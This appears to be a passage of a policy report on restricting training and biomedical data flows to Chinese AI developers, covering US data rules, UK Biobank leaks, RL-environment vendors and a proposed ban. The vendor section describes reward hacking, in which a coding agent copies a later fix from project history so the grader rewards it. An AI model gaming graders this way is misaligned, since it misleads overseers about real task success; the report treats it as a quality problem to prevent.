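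The second dataset holds the medical records of 50,000 patients, with their names removed. Selling it is illegal because the rule covers health data on more than 10,000 people, even without names. Selling the records of 8,000 patients would be legal under this rule, unless the set also exceeded a lower threshold for another type of data, such as genome sequences for more than 100 people. The hospital could instead hire the Chinese developer to build a diagnostic tool. This vendor agreement would be legal if the hospital followed the security requirements and the set contained no bulk genomic data.

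The third consists of 10,000 coding tasks with automatic graders, written by American engineers at great expense. The tasks describe software faults rather than people, so the company can sell them to Hangzhou without getting a licence or telling anyone. Most reinforcement-learning environments are also outside the rule. The rule would cover a simulated bank if the vendor filled it with real customers' accounts, but invented accounts would normally work just as well. Some people now propose extending the rule to this kind of data.

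The rule covers some chatbot conversations but not others. A developer could not sell a Chinese company logs in which more than 10,000 American users discussed their health, even with names removed. It could sell most conversations about programming, once it had removed account details and other linked identifiers.

Under the rule, a Chinese developer can therefore still buy most of what a frontier model needs, but not records that are mainly useful for medicine, finance, advertising and surveillance. DeepSeek released V4 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 after the rule took effect. Neither company has said that it wanted American health records, and lacking them probably would not have held back a general model. The rule would matter more to a Chinese company that makes medical AI for American patients, because records from Chinese hospitals reflect different treatments and populations.

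### Enforcement and the 2024 broker statute

The Justice Department paused enforcement from 8 April to 8 July 2025 for companies trying in good faith to comply (Bantz, 2025, *DOJ Poised To Pounce On Data Security Violators*). Lawyers expected investigations to follow soon after, and the requirements for audits and certain reports took effect that October. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-July 2026 (eCFR, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*).

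No penalty under the program appears to have become public by early December 2026. In May 2026, the Department of Justice's program page listed rules and guidance but no enforcement actions. The lack of public penalties does not show whether companies are complying, because investigations under IEEPA often take years and stay confidential until they end. The department may also have trouble finding violations, since it depends heavily on sellers to report them.

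Congress has addressed the same problem in a separate law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA). It became law in April 2024 as part of a foreign-aid package and took effect that June, according to Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025). The act, which the FTC enforces, bars data brokers from providing Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies that those countries control.

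PADFAA is stricter than the Data Security Program in some respects. It has no minimum volume, so a broker may not sell even one person's medical file to a Chinese company. A 20% stake can bring a buyer under the ban, compared with 50% under the department's rule. PADFAA also counts private messages as sensitive data, which could matter to chatbot developers. But it applies only to companies that sell data they did not collect directly from the people it describes, and only to data that can be linked to a person or device. It therefore doesn't cover a hospital that sells its own patients' records, though the department's rule still prohibits the sale if the dataset is large enough. Neither covers coding tasks that contain no data about individuals.

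In February 2026 the FTC sent letters to 13 data brokers reminding them of the law. It was concerned about offers of data that showed whether people belonged to the armed forces, and it warned that each violation could cost more than $50,000. The letters imposed no penalties and were unrelated to AI training.

Private plaintiffs have also started to use the department's rule. It gives them no right to sue, so they rely on older privacy laws. The federal wiretap statute, for example, lets a party to a communication record it unless the purpose is to commit a crime, and plaintiffs argue that sending the recorded data to a Chinese company in breach of the rule is such a crime. In February 2026 a customer sued the American arm of Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, in a federal court in California, alleging that trackers on its website exposed Americans' data to its Chinese parent in violation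 of the rule. Lenovo said it did not share customers' data improperly. Trackers are an easy target for such lawsuits because anyone with a web browser can inspect them, whereas outsiders have no similar way to discover that a company has sold a set of hospital records.

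## Restricted genomic and health data

The American bulk-data rule is strictest about genomes, and genomes linked to medical records are among the hardest data for an AI developer to find elsewhere. Data from a study that has followed half a million people for twenty years may be held in only one place, where a committee decides who can use them, whereas copies of a popular web page exist all over the world.

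### Why models of biology need particular data

A general language model can learn what a gene does from thousands of textbooks, articles and forum posts that repeat the same facts, so one missing source hardly matters. Models of biology learn from measurements, such as DNA sequences, protein structures or a patient's lifetime record of diagnoses. If nobody has taken a measurement, or its owner won't share it, the model has few other ways to learn that information.

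Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. As a safety precaution, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 then performed poorly on tests involving human viruses. The protein model ESM3 also did noticeably worse on viral benchmarks when viral proteins were left out of its training data. Removing one archive from a general language model's training data would rarely leave such a clear gap. Later work found that further training can partly undo the effects of such omissions.

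Compute is less of an obstacle here. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fifth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed. Medical models can be far smaller. Delphi-2M, which European researchers published in 2025, predicts a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases with only about two million parameters. It can be trained on a single graphics card, but few organisations have close to the 400,000 health records it was trained on.

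Evo 2 and ESM3 were trained mostly on public sequence databases, which, like web pages, can't be withheld by a border rule. The data that institutions release only on application mostly describes people, and it is most useful for predicting disease and finding drugs.

### The NIH ban

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's biomedical research agency, holds a great deal of this data. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced on 2 April 2025 that institutions in the six countries of concern would lose access to NIH's controlled-access repositories on 4 April. These repositories release data only to researchers whose applications NIH has approved.

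The Justice Department's rule counts genomic data on more than 100 people as bulk, but NIH still needed its own ban because the rule exempts official government business. According to Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025), this exemption frees much federally funded research from many parts of the rule.

The repositories hold data on cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health, addiction and adolescent brain development, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. One is a database of cancer statistics that scientists in China used heavily. NIH told the outlet that it was also ending ongoing projects. The restrictions harm medical research, but no AI developer is publicly known to have given up a model because of them.

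The notice bars institutions by location and does not mention ownership, so on its face a Chinese company's laboratory in Boston could still apply, though NIH could turn it down. NIH also restricted use of the data for generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing Security Measures NIH Controlled Access Data*. In September 2025 NIH adopted a security policy for human biospecimens such as blood and tissue, which a foreign laboratory could use to regenerate the genomic data.

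In December, NIH (2025) proposed making its rules on controlled data consistent. AMIA (2026), an association of medical informatics specialists, replied that rigid security standards would burden poorer institutions. It asked NIH to allow responsible international collaboration and to support AI development inside the controlled environments.

### UK Biobank and its Chinese users

UK Biobank, a British charity with genomes, health records and blood samples from about 500,000 volunteers, took the opposite approach. Since 2012 it has been open to approved researchers from most of the world for health research in the public interest. It held a meeting in Beijing in 2019 to encourage Chinese researchers to use the data, according to its oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026).

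In April 2025 *The Guardian* reported that researchers in China would be able to use UK Biobank participants' records from their family doctors, despite Western intelligence agencies' fears about China. Press coverage of Chinese access led 166 participants to withdraw. According to *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), UK Biobank had long argued that scientific value and compliance, not geopolitics, should decide who gets data. But in 2025 it agreed with the government and the health service to hold back the family doctors' records until it could check what researchers took off its platform. The government approved access to the records in February 2026, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026).

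On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, an Alibaba consumer marketplace. UK Biobank found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records with the names removed. One of those three listings described its data as covering all 500,000 participants.

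At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate outside the approved project had used a colleague's login to export data. A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had done much the same. In June, UK Biobank still could not fully explain the remaining listing. It believes nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and does not know what the sellers wanted.

Since 2024, UK Biobank had made almost all researchers work on its own cloud platform, which blocked downloads of participants' records. Researchers could still download their results, but nobody checked whether those files contained the records themselves. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the data and exported it as results.

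UK Biobank could trace the listings because the coded identifiers in the data matched particular projects, so a screenshot was enough to point to a hospital. But someone had to find the screenshot first, and an independent risk expert concluded that without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known about the sales.

UK Biobank banned four Chinese hospitals and, at the government's request, closed the platform to everyone on 23 April. It had to notify 28,582 researchers, some of whom lost analyses that were still running. On 2 July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out how holders of genomic data should make it available. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, says in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) that the guidance calls for secure environments and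 controls on international access.

In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would not be able to download anything, and institutions would have to confirm that they had deleted the data from finished projects. The reopening was delayed, and on 13 November Caixin reported that an outside security company had approved the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for the government. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening.

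Genomics England, which holds another British collection, had been stricter from the start. Its *Privacy notice* describes its research environment as "a reading library not a lending library", and foreign researchers can use it only if their country meets Genomics England's conditions.

### Biosecurity data levels

Health records are sensitive because of the people they describe. Data on dangerous viruses raises a different concern, that a model trained on it could help someone cause harm. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose sorting such data into five biosecurity data levels, with stricter controls at each higher level.

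| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms |

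The rules would cover only newly created data, and Level 0 would have no restrictions. For the most sensitive levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure environment, and staff would check anything the researchers wanted to take out. The environment would also prevent researchers from removing the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

Unlike a transfer rule, this last condition applies to the training run itself, because the data's owner hosts the training and can see who is doing it. But existing environments serve ordinary health research and would need special computing clusters for large training runs.

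*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data after a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The proposal is still untested. It assumes that a model needs data closely related to an ability in order to gain it, and the paper says the proposed levels would have to be revised if models turned out to generalise well from more ordinary data.

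*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a practical objection. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but officials would have to recognise the outbreak quickly, and in January 2020 many did not. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns more generally that restricting large amounts of data is impractical and would probably hinder research. The five levels would restrict less data, provided officials keep the upper ones small.

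### Copies, substitutes and the cost to medicine

Many specialised models need genomic and health data, and the holders of that data can refuse new applicants. They have much less control over data they have already released. Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download participants' data. About 1,500 institutions had this access, and about 700 of them have not confirmed that they deleted the data.

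Whole genomes are an exception, because UK Biobank never allowed anyone to download them. They take up petabytes, and copying a single petabyte at 10 gigabits per second takes more than nine days, so the platform's operator has a fair chance of noticing. A table of diagnoses is much smaller and easy to pass off as results. Checking every file by hand would take UK Biobank more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system that it hopes to have working in 2027.

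UK Biobank's report also warns that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce them, so checking results files would not be enough if researchers could take trained models away.

Chinese developers also have substitutes at home. The China Kadoorie Biobank, which Chinese scientists run with the University of Oxford, has followed more than 510,000 Chinese adults since the 2000s, and Chinese hospitals treat far more patients than British ones. Chinese records may well be better than British or American ones for a company that makes medical AI for Chinese patients. They are less useful for studying variants that are rare in China, or for selling a product in Europe. But Delphi-2M, which was trained on British records, lost only a modest amount of accuracy when tested on data from 1.9 million Danes, so records from one country can partly substitute for another's.

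China restricts its own collections in much the same way. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) reports that foreigners may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in the country. They must work with a Chinese institution, and joint projects need approval from the National Health Commission. Smugglers have evaded the controls on physical samples. In 2025 customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a ring that had illegally exported more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026). Smugglers usually send such blood to Hong Kong for fetal sex tests, which mainland China forbids, so the case provides little evidence about demand from AI developers.

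Medicine would lose the most if every country closed its collections. Researchers studying a rare disease may need patients from many countries to find enough cases, and a model trained on one population can work badly for others. UK Biobank's closure showed that a few people's misconduct can set thousands of researchers back by more than half a year. A narrower response, such as letting foreign scientists work inside a secure environment without taking records out, would preserve much of the research while limiting who could train on the data.

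Governments increasingly treat these collections as strategic assets. In October 2026 Sovereign AI, a British state-backed programme, awarded £1.57 million for immune profiles of 80,000 UK Biobank blood samples, according to EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026). That is about £20 a sample, so new measurements can be cheap for whoever already has the blood. A rival without it would have to recruit volunteers and wait years to learn who fell ill. War on the Rocks quotes the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology as concluding that dominance in biotechnology will depend on "who controls the most complete, accurate, and secure biological datasets".

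This may prove right for biotechnology, which makes restricted biological data the best case for data controls so far. But the controls work mainly on new data and on data that never leaves its owner's computers. They could delay a foreign developer of medical or biological models, perhaps by years if it needed a particular population's records. They would do little to slow a developer of general models, because those models can learn biology from published papers.

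Specialised data could still affect what general models can do. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues point out that scientists are already combining biological models with general reasoning models and agents. A general agent could get biological predictions from a specialised model without training on the underlying data. If the specialised model ran only inside a secure environment, its host could decide which agents had access to it, but anyone with enough chips and text could still train a general agent.

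## American training-data vendors and the proposal to bar sales to Chinese labs

General agents learn much of their office work and programming from practice tasks that companies build for sale. The best-known of these training-data vendors, including Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and AfterQuery, are American, and they reportedly supply both American and Chinese developers. Their tasks mostly use fictional companies and faulty software, so the Justice Department's rule on personal data does not cover most of them. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) proposed a new rule barring vendors from selling to leading Chinese laboratories.

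### How vendors build an environment

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments, or simulated workplaces. One environment they describe is a working clone of Excel for the model to use. Each task adds an instruction, such as making a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. One clone can support hundreds of tasks. Vendors often deliver the product as a Docker container, a software package that runs on almost any server.

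Engineers can build the software, but they need professionals to define good work. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design the tasks, write expected solutions and decide how the grader awards points. According to Dagher, Mercor assembled 256 professionals for one evaluation suite, including former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers, with almost 13 years' experience on average. Each spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software, a total of 1,280 to 2,560 days of expert labour.

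The vendor then has to make the tasks hard to cheat on. A coding agent might look through a project's history, find the later version in which a programmer fixed the fault, and copy the fix. The grader would reward the copying, and the model would learn to cheat. This problem is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said it was their main concern about quality. One founder said it took "many many iterations" to check for it.

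Tasks must also have the right difficulty. The training procedure compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts. If it succeeds 2% of the time and makes 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73, or 73%

At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 6%, and most of the computing time is wasted. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A lab therefore keeps going back to its vendors for harder tasks as its model improves.

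Barber and Denain also collected prices from a handful of insiders, only one of whom gave the figure for a detailed replica.

| What a laboratory buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A contract with one vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

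Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A vendor that expects to sell the same package to four or five laboratories would have to charge about that much for exclusivity to make up for the lost sales. Dagher takes the premium as evidence that laboratories place great value on having data their rivals lack, but it shows that several customers want the same data, and is weaker evidence of how far behind a laboratory would fall without it.

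### What Chinese laboratories buy

In August 2026 *Forbes* reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter's account of the report, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave *Forbes* the figure, based on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance rather than on contracts or accounts. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments.

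Individual vendors' known sales to Chinese laboratories add up to much less than $500 million a year. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, and reportedly got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories. If roughly half of the $614 million came in the second quarter, that is about $6 million a quarter, or $25 million a year. AfterQuery reportedly has at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Surge, Turing and the smaller vendors would have to account for most of the remaining $425 million. That is possible, since Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion, but the $500 million is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

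The evidence that American vendors sell training data to Chinese labs is stronger than the evidence of how much they sell. Roko's Basilisk reports that Tencent brought a list of data it wanted to buy to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese labs, and said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. EconoTimes cautions that the evidence varied between vendors and that not all nine necessarily sold environments.

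Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but says they bring in less than 1% of revenue (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, 4 December 2026). Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win over Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

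### Did the data improve Chinese models?

Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that they thought Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. They believed these had "played a huge part" in improving the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Dagher quotes the claim but leaves out "we think" and "we believe". Kourabi and Patel published no purchase records or experiment to support the claim. Moonshot also generates a lot of its own agent data.

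To properly test how much Surge's environments helped, Moonshot would have to train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on the environments and the other on the data it would have used without them. It would then compare the two on tasks from an independent source, and repeat the runs because reinforcement learning can give different results each time. Only the developer could run this experiment on its own models. Dated contracts would show that the data arrived before training, but not how much it helped.

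Mercor has published a simpler comparison. Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight Alibaba model, according to EconoTimes. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved on its first try rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the prices in the table, the training tasks would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million, which is very little for a gain of 11 percentage points.

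But Mercor has an interest in the result, and it compared the model only before and after training, without training a second copy on cheaper data. The gain suggests that training on expert tasks can make an already capable model better at similar work, but it is not evidence that Alibaba would have needed an American vendor to get the same improvement.

### Dagher's proposal

Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, wants the president to sign another executive order, this time declaring an emergency over companies that provide AI development services to countries of concern. The Justice Department would then extend its Data Security Program to categories such as training environments and expert-written reasoning traces, which are worked examples of how a professional solves a problem. It would also list Chinese developers by name, and update the lists of categories and developers as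 the technology changes.

The proposal would bar vendors from selling to listed developers. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to find out who owned the customer and what model the data would train, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs. These checks go further than an ordinary identity check because a company in Singapore could identify itself truthfully and still be buying for a laboratory in Beijing.

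Dagher also relies on an existing reward scheme for people who report violations of IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the current program. The scheme pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, drawn from a $300 million fund. If a vendor had to pay a $100 million penalty, the employee who reported it might collect $10 million to $30 million, a strong incentive for anyone who sees the contract. Most of the vendors' contractors would probably have little to report, because someone who writes accounting tasks at home may not know which lab will use them.

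A ban would have to comply with the First Amendment and with IEEPA's exception for "informational materials", known as the Berman Amendment. Dagher would avoid conflict with both by regulating the service of making data to a customer's specifications. The rule would exempt public environments and datasets. This approach has some precedent, because the current program relies on a similar distinction.

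The proposed ban fits custom orders better than ready-made packages. *Forbes* described standardised datasets that vendors offer to several buyers, and Roko's Basilisk calls Chinese laboratories their most eager customers. A vendor could argue that a finished collection of expert essays and worked solutions is closer to a textbook than to a service. The argument would be weaker for a clone of Salesforce, which is mostly working software. If courts accepted the argument for written material, the ban could fail to cover some of the data that Chinese laboratories can most easily buy through intermediaries.

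### Few sellers and few buyers

Dagher's best argument that a ban could be enforced is that officials would have few companies to check. By one industry count he cites, four American vendors have more than 75% of the market. A vendor has only a handful of large customers, whereas a chatbot company has to check millions. Officials could ask every major vendor for its customer list and read all of them.

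The rest of the market is harder to supervise. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. The nine vendors ChinaTalk names include Abundant, Pareto and Eaglepoint as well as the larger companies. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo doubts that the new companies have any lasting advantage over competitors, which implies that others could enter the business. A start-up with one Chinese customer may also depend on that customer too heavily to ask it difficult questions.

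Voluntary restraint has already failed once. Scale AI, then one of the largest vendors, withdrew from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but its rivals kept selling. A legal ban would at least bind all American vendors, so a company that refused a Chinese order would not lose it to an American competitor.

Repeated orders should make violations easier to detect. Dagher describes labs that run experiments, find what their model still cannot do and return for more data. A disguised buyer would have to keep sending detailed requests, discussing broken tasks and paying large invoices for months or years. This business relationship would leave emails, bank transfers and people who remember it, even though the files would be easy to hide.

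### Getting around the ban

The obvious first way for Chinese labs to try to get around the ban is to buy through foreign affiliates. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed supplying advanced AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Dagher's ownership check should catch affiliates like these, because they don't hide who owns them.

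Chinese labs' affiliates inside the United States are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that the Chinese developer MiniMax had 16 open positions in San Francisco alone. The Justice Department's current rule treats a Chinese company's American subsidiary as a US person. If officials reused that definition, the subsidiary could buy environments and train on them in California. To prevent this, the new rule would have to cover the American subsidiaries of listed developers and apply to the resulting model as well as the data.

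An independent reseller is harder to stop than an affiliate. It could buy a ready-made package, copy the container and secretly pass it on. Vendors could plant a different canary token in each customer's copy to help trace leaks, and refuse to fix broken tasks for customers who could not explain how they use the data. These measures would protect custom work fairly well, but a lab that wanted only last year's standard package could probably still get it.

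Vendors outside the United States could still sell openly to Chinese labs. Appen, an Australian company that has been labelling data for longer than most of its competitors, increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to The Information. *Feeding the machine* put laboratories' spending on such data at more than $10 billion in 2025. Vendors abroad could replace the American sales, which *Forbes* put at $500 million, by supplying about 5% of that amount. Washington could ask Australia and other allies to adopt the same rule. Foreign vendors that also want American customers might drop Chinese ones without being asked, and those without American customers would lack the experience of filling demanding orders.

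China is also building its own data industry. Kourabi and Patel say Chinese venture capital firms are trying to set up cheaper local vendors. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the National Data Administration called for industry experts to play a larger role in preparing training data, including data for reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert platforms pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task, or roughly $15 to $75. American vendors charge far more, although their price also covers building and checking the training environment.

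The best reply to this objection concerns the quality of what Chinese vendors supply. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one, Dagher reports. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, describe Chinese vendors' environments as unreliable. They also say that two thirds of the environments released by the phone maker Xiaomi leaked information through their version history, which lets a coding agent copy the fix. They run a safety organisation that wants to audit such environments, so they have some stake in the problem, but anyone can check the claim about Xiaomi against its files.

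Chinese laboratories can still get good data if their vendors are poor. According to *The data industry is still immature*, they usually find it better to build environments themselves, and ByteDance and Alibaba have annotation teams to help. Barber and Denain heard that American laboratories are also doing "substantially more in-housing", partly to save the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities secret. For a Chinese laboratory, the main drawback of building in-house would be the researchers' time it takes.

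A laboratory could also hire the experts directly. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*), so a laboratory that recruited its own would save the vendor's margin. Dagher's rule could forbid Americans to do this work for listed developers, but it would be difficult to enforce against thousands of freelancers and could not bind a lawyer in London or an engineer in Bengaluru. It would also raise the question of what professional knowledge a citizen may sell abroad. Dagher would presumably answer that recruiting is the easy part. One founder quoted by Barber and Denain said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality is hard.

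Public environments are a good substitute in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and kept those that programmers had accepted and that came with tests. A language model wrote installation instructions for each one, and the software then checked that at least one test failed before the fix and passed afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, 4.7% of the original changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, and the company Prime Intellect runs a public hub for many kinds of environments.

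The same method works less well for law or finance, where contracts have no equivalent of a failing test and most documents are private. Generated environments may eventually fill that gap. The *AutoEnv* project, described in *The Training Grounds* (2026), made them for about $4 each. But the most valuable tasks, which involve long pieces of work, are still expensive to build, according to the same guide. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models.

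### The response in Washington

In late August, Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said vendors that want government contracts must stop helping companies the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). China's state press treated this as another sign of American anxiety. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (Global Times, 2026) pointed out that one of the vendors got only about 2% of its revenue from China.

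McCaul's approach would be simpler than Dagher's, since an agency can choose its contractors without declaring an emergency, but it would also be weaker. Surge's contracts with the US Army and Air Force were small, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), and a vendor might rather give up a small federal contract than a large Chinese one. A vendor with no government work could ignore the condition, and a Chinese developer that the Pentagon had not listed could keep buying data.

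*New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered an October report that called the sales a risk to national security and American technological leadership. In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule that The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described as part of a wider clampdown on Chinese access to chips and tokens. The data sales were apparently still legal in early December, when Foody publicly discussed Mercor's Chinese customers and founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling to them.

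Sean Cai, a data consultant, told *Forbes* that a ban on sales to Chinese labs would damage American open-source work, because only the two or three richest laboratories could afford to build their own networks of experts. He presumably means that smaller laboratories depend on vendors that would struggle without Chinese revenue. Mercor seems unlikely to struggle if China brings in 1% or 2% of its sales. The risk is more plausible for a young company like AfterQuery, whose Chinese customers reportedly pay it tens of millions of dollars a year.

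### What replacement would cost

Suppose a ban worked perfectly and the six Chinese labs had to replace all $500 million of American data every year. The substitutes might cost 50%, 100% or 200% more, including extra staff, failed tasks and computing time. The last column compares this extra cost with the $12.4 billion of private investment in Chinese AI that AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* cites from Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

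| Replacement costs | New yearly bill | Additional cost | Average per laboratory | Share of $12.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more | $750 million | $250 million | $42 million | 2% |
| 100% more | $1 billion | $500 million | $83 million | 4% |
| 200% more | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $167 million | 8% |

These shares probably overstate the burden, since private investment figures leave out much of what companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own profits. The additional cost could also be lower than in any row, because Chinese professionals charge less and laboratories would stop buying data they didn't need. A company the size of ByteDance would find even the highest cost unpleasant but could survive it.

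Bad replacement data could cost more than its price suggests. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 of compute on each task over its lifetime. If all $500 million went on tasks at $1,000 each, the laboratories would be buying 500,000 a year. If one in five replacements turned out to be useless, they would waste:

500,000 tasks × 0.2 × $2,400 = $240 million

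This is almost as much as the extra cost in the first row. Mechanize, which sells environments, assumes a price of $15 per million tokens in its estimate, probably more than a lab pays to run its own model. But Chinese labs are short of chips, so they cannot easily replace the lost computing time even if they have the money.

The delay caused by a ban could matter more than either expense. Chinese laboratories would keep the environments they already own, and Kourabi and Patel note that laboratories reuse purchased website replicas for later models. A ban would slow a laboratory down once a new model had outgrown the old tasks and nobody there was ready to make harder ones. Roko's Basilisk says a packaged dataset spares its buyer months of trial and error, which gives a rough idea of how long the delay might be. A few months seems plausible in office work, finance and law, and less in programming,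 where public tasks are plentiful. If replacing the data took a year, a laboratory's agents could fall a model generation or more behind in those fields, and spending an extra $167 million would not quickly close the gap.

The delay would probably be longest for smaller Chinese developers. ByteDance and Alibaba have annotation teams, platforms for recruiting experts and enough money to run several attempts at once. A start-up such as Moonshot has fewer people and might have to take researchers off other work to build environments. An effective ban could therefore change which Chinese companies stay close to the frontier, even if China as a whole stayed close.

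## Carrying data abroad to reach chips in Malaysia

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and many Chinese developers now train in countries where they can rent those chips, which requires getting their data there. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how one company moved its data.

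### Sixty hard drives

Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Some later accounts give a total of 4.8 petabytes, which wrongly counts 80 terabytes for each drive.

The engineers' employer, which the *Journal* did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. If each server held eight H100s, the usual number, the company had about 2,400 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about four months to perform the roughly 10²⁵ operations used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

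The engineers carried the drives by hand because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. A 10-gigabit-per-second line would move the 80 terabytes in about 18 hours, so they must have expected a far slower connection out of China. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take 74 days.

The engineers spent more than eight weeks optimising the data and adjusting the training program before they flew out, because major changes would be hard to make once the data had left China. They later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. This was about 1% of the volume they had taken out.

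The developer took the data to the chips because the data was easy to move. Bringing the servers into China had become harder as Southeast Asian authorities cracked down on such shipments.

### The companies between the developer and the chips

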